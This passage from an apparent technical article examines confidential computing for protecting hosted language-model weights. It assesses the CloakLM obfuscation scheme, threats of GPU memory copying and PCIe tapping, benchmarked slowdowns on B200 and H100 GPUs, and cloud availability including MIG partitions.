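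Many companies, however, run customised versions of public models, and a thief could probably put the scattered pages back in order by matching each one to the nearest page of the public version. The bit-flip attacks also showed that GPU page tables are stored in the same memory chips as the weights, so a complete copy of the memory would presumably include the tables that record the order of the pages. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read those tables, and they describe their goal as making theft harder, not as secrecy.

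Their paper also makes the threat from outsiders sound more established than it is. It says an attack it calls TunnelS can copy GPU memory from a host that has no part in running the model. This appears to be the attack in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, which passed data between tenants only through a slow covert channel. There is better evidence for the threat of tapping the PCIe link. An earlier attack, Hermes, reconstructed neural networks exactly from recorded traffic, and Jain and colleagues simulated such a tap in their tests. Confidential computing already encrypts that link, so CloakLM's protection against tapping mainly helps tenants without confidential computing.

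### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid published their benchmark in June 2026. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that the protection adds little overhead, but their method is sound. They ran the same models from the same disks on one server with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then with it off.

A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight when the software was well configured. An 8-billion-parameter model running on one GPU with standard software lost 34% to 39%.

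Much of the cost comes from telling the GPU what to do. Each time the CPU submits a GPU kernel, the command has to cross an encrypted channel. This took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, a difference of about 12. A delay that small matters because producing one token can take many submissions. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM worked on eight answers at once, so each decode step produced eight tokens:

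- Protection off: 8 tokens ÷ 1,772 tokens per second = 4.51 milliseconds per step
- Protection on: 8 tokens ÷ 1,179 tokens per second = 6.79 milliseconds per step
- Difference: 2.28 milliseconds, or about 185 submissions at 12.3 microseconds each

The model therefore lost a third of its throughput, although encrypting and decrypting data used only 0.5% of the CPU's time. The delay per step is fixed, so it slows longer steps by a smaller percentage. If a larger batch took 15 milliseconds per step, the 2.28-millisecond delay would add only 15%.

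Developers can avoid most of these submissions with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU kernels that the CPU starts with a single command. Confidential computing made an artificial decode step with 181 kernels take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The 12 microseconds is a minimum, however. Without a graph, the artificial test took about 21 microseconds longer per kernel, and Asad and Grunseid measured 31 when all eight GPUs were in one protected group.

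The loss of 34% to 39% had a different cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode this copy made the program wait. Moving the copy to a separate thread solved the problem. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU typically lost about 1% or less, and 6.5% in the worst test. A company that tries confidential computing on an older version of its serving software could easily mistake this kind of software problem for slow hardware.

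The figures of 1% to 3% also depend on fairly long answers. During prefill, the GPUs exchange a lot of data over encrypted NVLink, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. On eight GPUs, the 229-billion-parameter model lost 1.1% with answers of 2,048 tokens and 14.4% with answers of 256. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a contributor to NVIDIA's developer forum promised encryption at or near the link's full speed, but Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 18% less bandwidth, and small transfers between GPUs took about four times as long.

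Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. The benchmark's summary gives a slowdown of 10% to 13%, but omits one of the three tests, in which training with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer.

Other measurements of inference fall in a similar range. NVIDIA's own tests on the B300 found performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so the "98%" of normal performance that it advertises is close to the best case. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4.4% to 7.5% on an H100 rented from Azure. They also ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an Intel CPU with TDX and no GPU, which keeps the weights in encrypted main memory. With small batches, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The two cost about the same once the batch reached 128 requests.

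Confidential mode slows bulk data transfers the most. Without protection, the B200 received data from main memory at 51.6 gigabytes per second. With it, Asad and Grunseid report about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another. Loading the 28-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take between 3 and 8 seconds instead of about half a second, which hardly matters if the model is loaded once a day. But a service that keeps part of its model or KV cache in main memory would be slowed continually. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the largest models, which need several servers, are harder to run in this mode.

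### Where tenants can rent it, and whether MIG qualifies

In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that only two clouds, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, offered confidential computing on H100s in production, and that none offered it on the B100. NVIDIA now supports it on the RTX PRO 6000, B200 and B300, but a provider has to enable it and have suitable CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected group of 72 GPUs for the next generation, Rubin. Such a group would remove much of the difficulty with very large models.

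All of this assumes that a tenant rents at least one whole GPU. NVIDIA also advertises confidential computing with MIG partitions, which would suit customers with smaller models, but the documentation is less clear. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur lists two modes, single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough. NVIDIA's driver release notes describe the Hopper mode as one GPU for each confidential VM, and Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that confidential computing excluded MIG. *Behind Bars* tested partitions only without confidential computing.

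Nobody appears to have published a test of confidential computing and GPU partitioning together. Before relying on the combination, a tenant should ask the provider which driver release supports it and whether the attestation report covers the partition. Even if the combination works as advertised, it would probably not hide the delays that a neighbour's kernel launches cause inside the GPU.
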